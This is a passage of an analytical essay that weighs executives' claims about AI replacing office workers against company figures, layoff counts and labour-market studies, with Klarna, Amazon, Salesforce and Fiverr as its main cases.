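Klarna went public on 10 September 2025 at $40 a share. By 16 November 2026 the price had dropped to $13.63, according to Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026), although the business was growing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.01 billion and the loss was smaller than a year earlier, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

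In November 2025 Siemiatkowski put the assistant's work at 853 full-time equivalents and its savings at about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna did not update the first figure in its results announcements of February, May and August 2026. The increase may owe more to Klarna's growth than to better AI. The company had 114 million customers in the third quarter of 2025, up from 87 million a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*, and more customers ask more questions. (In November 2026 Klarna also announced a personal assistant for shopping and bookings, which it calls the "Klarna AI-assistant". That is a separate product.)

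Klarna's headcount kept falling, but more slowly than Siemiatkowski had expected. In February, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1.24 million per employee and a 49% fall in headcount since 2022, which implies about 2,800 employees if it counted from the 5,527 at the end of that year. In May the company put revenue per employee at nearly $1.4 million, and City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* gave the fall in headcount as 50%. That suggests roughly 2,750 employees, compared with the 2,500 he had forecast for that month. Either Klarna hired about 350 people during the year, or fewer staff left than the fifth he had predicted.

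Revenue per employee also tends to overstate AI's effect, because it rises when sales grow for any reason and leaves out the contractors who do much of the support work. Klarna dropped the figure from its August announcement, in which Siemiatkowski said the company measured its progress by revenue minus transaction costs.

There is much less information about the human support he promised. Klarna said in its *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, that customers could ask for a person or a callback if the AI assistant could not solve their problem. The company still had contracts with customer service agencies, so it had not finished replacing outsourced staff nine months after the interview. Klarna does not appear to have published any number for the pilot since the original figure of two workers.

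Klarna (2026) reported in May that customer service and operations cost $55 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. In the second quarter, the cost rose 14%, from $51 million to $58 million (Klarna, 2026), while the number of active customers grew by only 8%. Klarna may have been spending more on human support, but exchange rates, extra business per customer or the "operations" part of the category could also explain the increase.

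## How the statements shaped beliefs about automation

News coverage combined the four executives' remarks with those from other companies into a single story, that AI was replacing office workers and chief executives had begun to admit it. Kaufman's warning, Jassy's forecast and Benioff's remark about 4,000 support jobs were all used as evidence for this story, while Siemiatkowski's change of mind became the usual evidence against it.

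### From separate remarks to one story

On 7 April 2025 Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, published a memo telling teams to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more staff. Three days later Goldman (2025), in *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud*, treated his memo and Kaufman's as parts of one trend. She wrote that AI was already starting to replace new hiring in knowledge industries and that most chief executives would not yet admit it publicly. On that reading, executives who spoke up confirmed the trend, and silence could not count as evidence against it because those who kept quiet were assumed to be hiding it.

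At the end of April Luis von Ahn of Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, published a memo that similarly let teams add people only if they could not automate more of their work. That made three such memos within a month, but Kaufman's account suggests they were not independent observations. He told Goldman that he had met many chief executives and had a sense that "this is becoming the consensus". If executives were picking up the view from one another, the three memos are much weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

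In June 2025, Jassy forecast that Amazon would need to hire fewer people because of AI, and in October the company cut 14,000 corporate roles. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reported that the cuts had set off fears of an AI "job apocalypse" and quoted Jassy's denial that AI was behind them. It then reminded readers of his June forecast. The reminder was fair, but it also suggested that AI had caused the cuts, which Jassy had just denied.

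The false report that Klarna had fired 700 employees and wanted them back was still appearing in August 2026. This shared mistake is good evidence that writers copied the story from one another, but it doesn't show that any reader, investor or employer changed their mind because of it.

The one clear sign of influence predates the 2025 statements. Teleperformance's shares fell after Klarna's announcement in early 2024, evidently because investors concluded that other clients would do what Klarna had done.

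### Four premises

A reader who concludes from the executives' statements that AI is replacing office workers in general has to accept four premises: the executive knows what AI is doing in the company and is sincere about it, the jobs really disappeared, AI was the reason, and other companies will follow. The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

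The case for the first premise is stronger than sceptics tend to admit. Executives see internal results long before outsiders do. Benioff could look up how many customers' questions his AI agents had answered last week, while economists wait months for employment data. Talking about job losses can also harm a company, since frightened employees may leave or resist the new tools. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, analysed millions of employee reviews with his colleagues. He wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and that a company's productivity was strongly associated with how its employees felt about AI. An executive who tells staff that AI is coming for their jobs may therefore be reducing the productivity gains he hopes for. People seldom make admissions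 that harm their own interests for no reason, so Kaufman's "radical candor", as he called it to Goldman, deserves some weight.

Reporters choose which executives the public hears from. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Memos saying that AI has changed nothing don't spread widely, so the four companies could be unusual even if their heads were perfectly honest. The surveyed executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which suggests that many of them know its abilities mainly from what others tell them.

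The second premise, that the jobs went, confuses cutting posts with dismissing people, as the Salesforce and Klarna cases showed. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to AI. Three per cent is fewer than 40 respondents, so the estimate is rough. Some people may also not know why their employer dismissed them, and the question could not count people whom a company never hired.

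### AI washing and the speakers' interests

The third premise, that AI was the cause, is open to the charge of AI washing, which means overstating AI's role in a job cut or in what a product can do. Executives have a motive to do this, because blaming a layoff on overhiring admits a mistake and blaming it on weak demand admits that business is bad, while crediting AI makes them sound ahead of the competition. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies were under "a lot of pressure to tell investors and boards that they're adopting AI".

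Investors do not appear to reward companies for AI layoffs on average, contrary to a common claim. Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price return after AI-related layoffs was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or near zero in more than half of the cases. There were exceptions, such as the payments company Block, whose shares jumped.

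That result doesn't refute the AI washing argument, though. An executive only has to expect a reward, and Block's example may be enough to create that expectation. The average also doesn't show how the shares would have moved if the company had given a worse reason. If admitting to weak demand would have lowered the share price by 3%, a company whose price stayed flat still benefited from citing AI.

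All four speakers had something to gain from being believed, and something to lose by speaking:

| Executive | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, Fiverr | Companies that avoid hiring may buy freelance work; investors who feared AI would see that he had a plan | Frightened staff; clients who use AI instead of freelancers |
| Jassy, Amazon | Amazon sells AI models, AI chips and a coding agent | Anxiety among about 350,000 corporate employees |
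| Benioff, Salesforce | The AI agents he praised are a Salesforce product | Customers with fewer employees may need fewer software licences |
| Siemiatkowski, Klarna | An efficient image before the share listing; later, customers who knew they could reach a person | Embarrassment over his earlier claims |

Benioff had the most direct interest, because his own support department was the best advertisement for the product he was selling. He could also observe the product most closely there, so his position made him both better informed and more biased.

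An executive's financial interest in AI makes his claims about it weaker evidence, but doesn't make them false. In an invented example, a reader starts out 50% sure that AI caused a certain job cut. A disinterested executive would credit AI 90% of the time when it was the cause and 10% of the time when it wasn't, so if he credits it, the reader should become 90% sure. An executive who sells AI would also credit it 90% of the time when it was the cause, but 60% of the time when it wasn't, so if he credits it, the reader should become only 60% sure. The reader would need other evidence to drop below 50%.

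Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is known for predicting a white-collar "bloodbath". Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Both statements could be true, since Amodei's is about the future and McCrory's is about the present. But both men work for a company that sells AI, so its commercial interest is not a reason to believe one over the other.

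Jassy's explanation for Amazon's 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 also fits poorly with AI washing. He attributed them to culture, even though he had publicly forecast that AI would shrink the workforce and had AI products to sell.

### Why layoff counts can't settle the cause

The figures reporters most often cite alongside such statements come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. In November 2026 employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, or 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up 160% from the same period of 2025, and for 214,218 since 2023.

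Over the same eleven months, announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share therefore rose from about 5% to 21%. AI may have caused more of the layoffs, or employers who would have said "restructuring" in 2025 may have said "AI" in 2026. The count would be the same either way, because it records the reasons employers give and nobody checks which tasks AI took over.

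If employers tend to exaggerate AI's role, counting more layoff announcements won't correct the total. Announcements can also understate AI's role, because a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna did, has no layoff to announce.

The monthly figures also change more abruptly than AI's abilities do. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October and almost 17 times as many in November. A few big employers can change the total substantially, and some of their plans span several years. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Human Resources Director pointed out that announced cuts do not always become job losses.

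### Evidence that doesn't depend on employers' explanations

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale studied the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If customer service fell from 3% of workers to 2% while nursing gained the difference, the mix would shift by one percentage point. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations it can most easily take over should shrink. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers reported broad stability in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Their update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between their measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

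This is good evidence against mass displacement but almost no evidence about any particular company. Even if AI had replaced all 4,000 of Benioff's support jobs, and all of them had been in the United States, that would be one in 40,000 US jobs.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far young workers' employment in the exposed groups fell short of the level it would have reached had it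 kept pace with the other three.

The 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer people; dismissals contributed little. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. Earlier editions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated those figures differently. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by 4 points over the next eleven months.

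AI is probably part of the explanation for this gap, though nobody can yet say how large a part. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that is hard to explain by interest rates. But the gap shrinks once the researchers allow for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarises the new edition, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

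Studies of recent graduates have reached different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Both results may be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed, and a decline in a few subjects can be too small to see in an average of all graduates.

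The "missing jobs" are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers who produced the estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US, also attributed the gap to people companies never hired, but warned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain some of it. The number of white-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall is growth that did not happen.

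These studies suggest that hiring freezes are a better guide to AI's early effects than large layoffs. Kaufman's remark about not hiring therefore fits the evidence better than his more widely quoted warning.

### Will other companies follow?

The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, far less than the public story suggested. A 0.7% cut to Amazon's corporate staff of 350,000 would be 2,450 jobs, about a twelfth of the 30,000 that Amazon cut in its two large rounds. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

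A larger survey found little sign that firms had already cut staff because of AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked US businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the past six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% said it had not changed. The last figure partly reflects the fact that only about 18% of firms were using AI at all. If every firm that reported a change was an AI user, about a quarter of users had seen an effect, with slightly more reporting an increase than a decrease.

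Surveys of chief executives alone have produced seemingly contradictory headlines. In October 2026, International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026) covered a survey of 400 American chief executives by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Two weeks later, Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) covered research by EY, another such firm. The headlines could both be true, because a company can hire more people and still shrink if enough others leave. But a reader who saw only one would misjudge how far executives agree.

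Companies might also follow without AI being the reason. If boards come to expect AI to reduce headcount, an executive may freeze hiring to satisfy them, whether or not the software can do the work. Ma found that some companies dismissed employees to free up money before investing heavily in AI. In that case the fourth premise would come true even though the third was false, and the statements would have helped cause the job losses they described.

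### Has anyone measured the statements' effect?

No poll or share-price study appears to isolate the effect of these four statements on public belief. YouGov asked workers what had happened to them but didn't ask what they had read. Ma's study measured investors' reactions to layoffs across many companies, rather than the effect of a memo or podcast on the public. The closest evidence is the fall in Teleperformance's shares, but that concerned Klarna's 2024 claim and only one company's investors.

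Executives' predictions in general have influenced what economists study. The Budget Lab's researchers opened their Brookings article with chief executives' talk of "bloodbaths", and Fairlie and Wu began their paper with the worries of Bill Gates and Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock. The political response is similarly broad. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, co-founded RAISE US, and Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents, has called for using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown present Sperling's proposal as a response to the possibility that AI will permanently reduce demand for workers, and do not link it to any statement by Kaufman, Jassy, Benioff or Siemiatkowski.

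An experiment could separate the effect of the statements from the effect of everything else people have heard about AI. Researchers could randomly split participants into three groups, show one group Jassy's June forecast, another his October denial and the third neither, then ask everyone how many office jobs they expect AI to replace.
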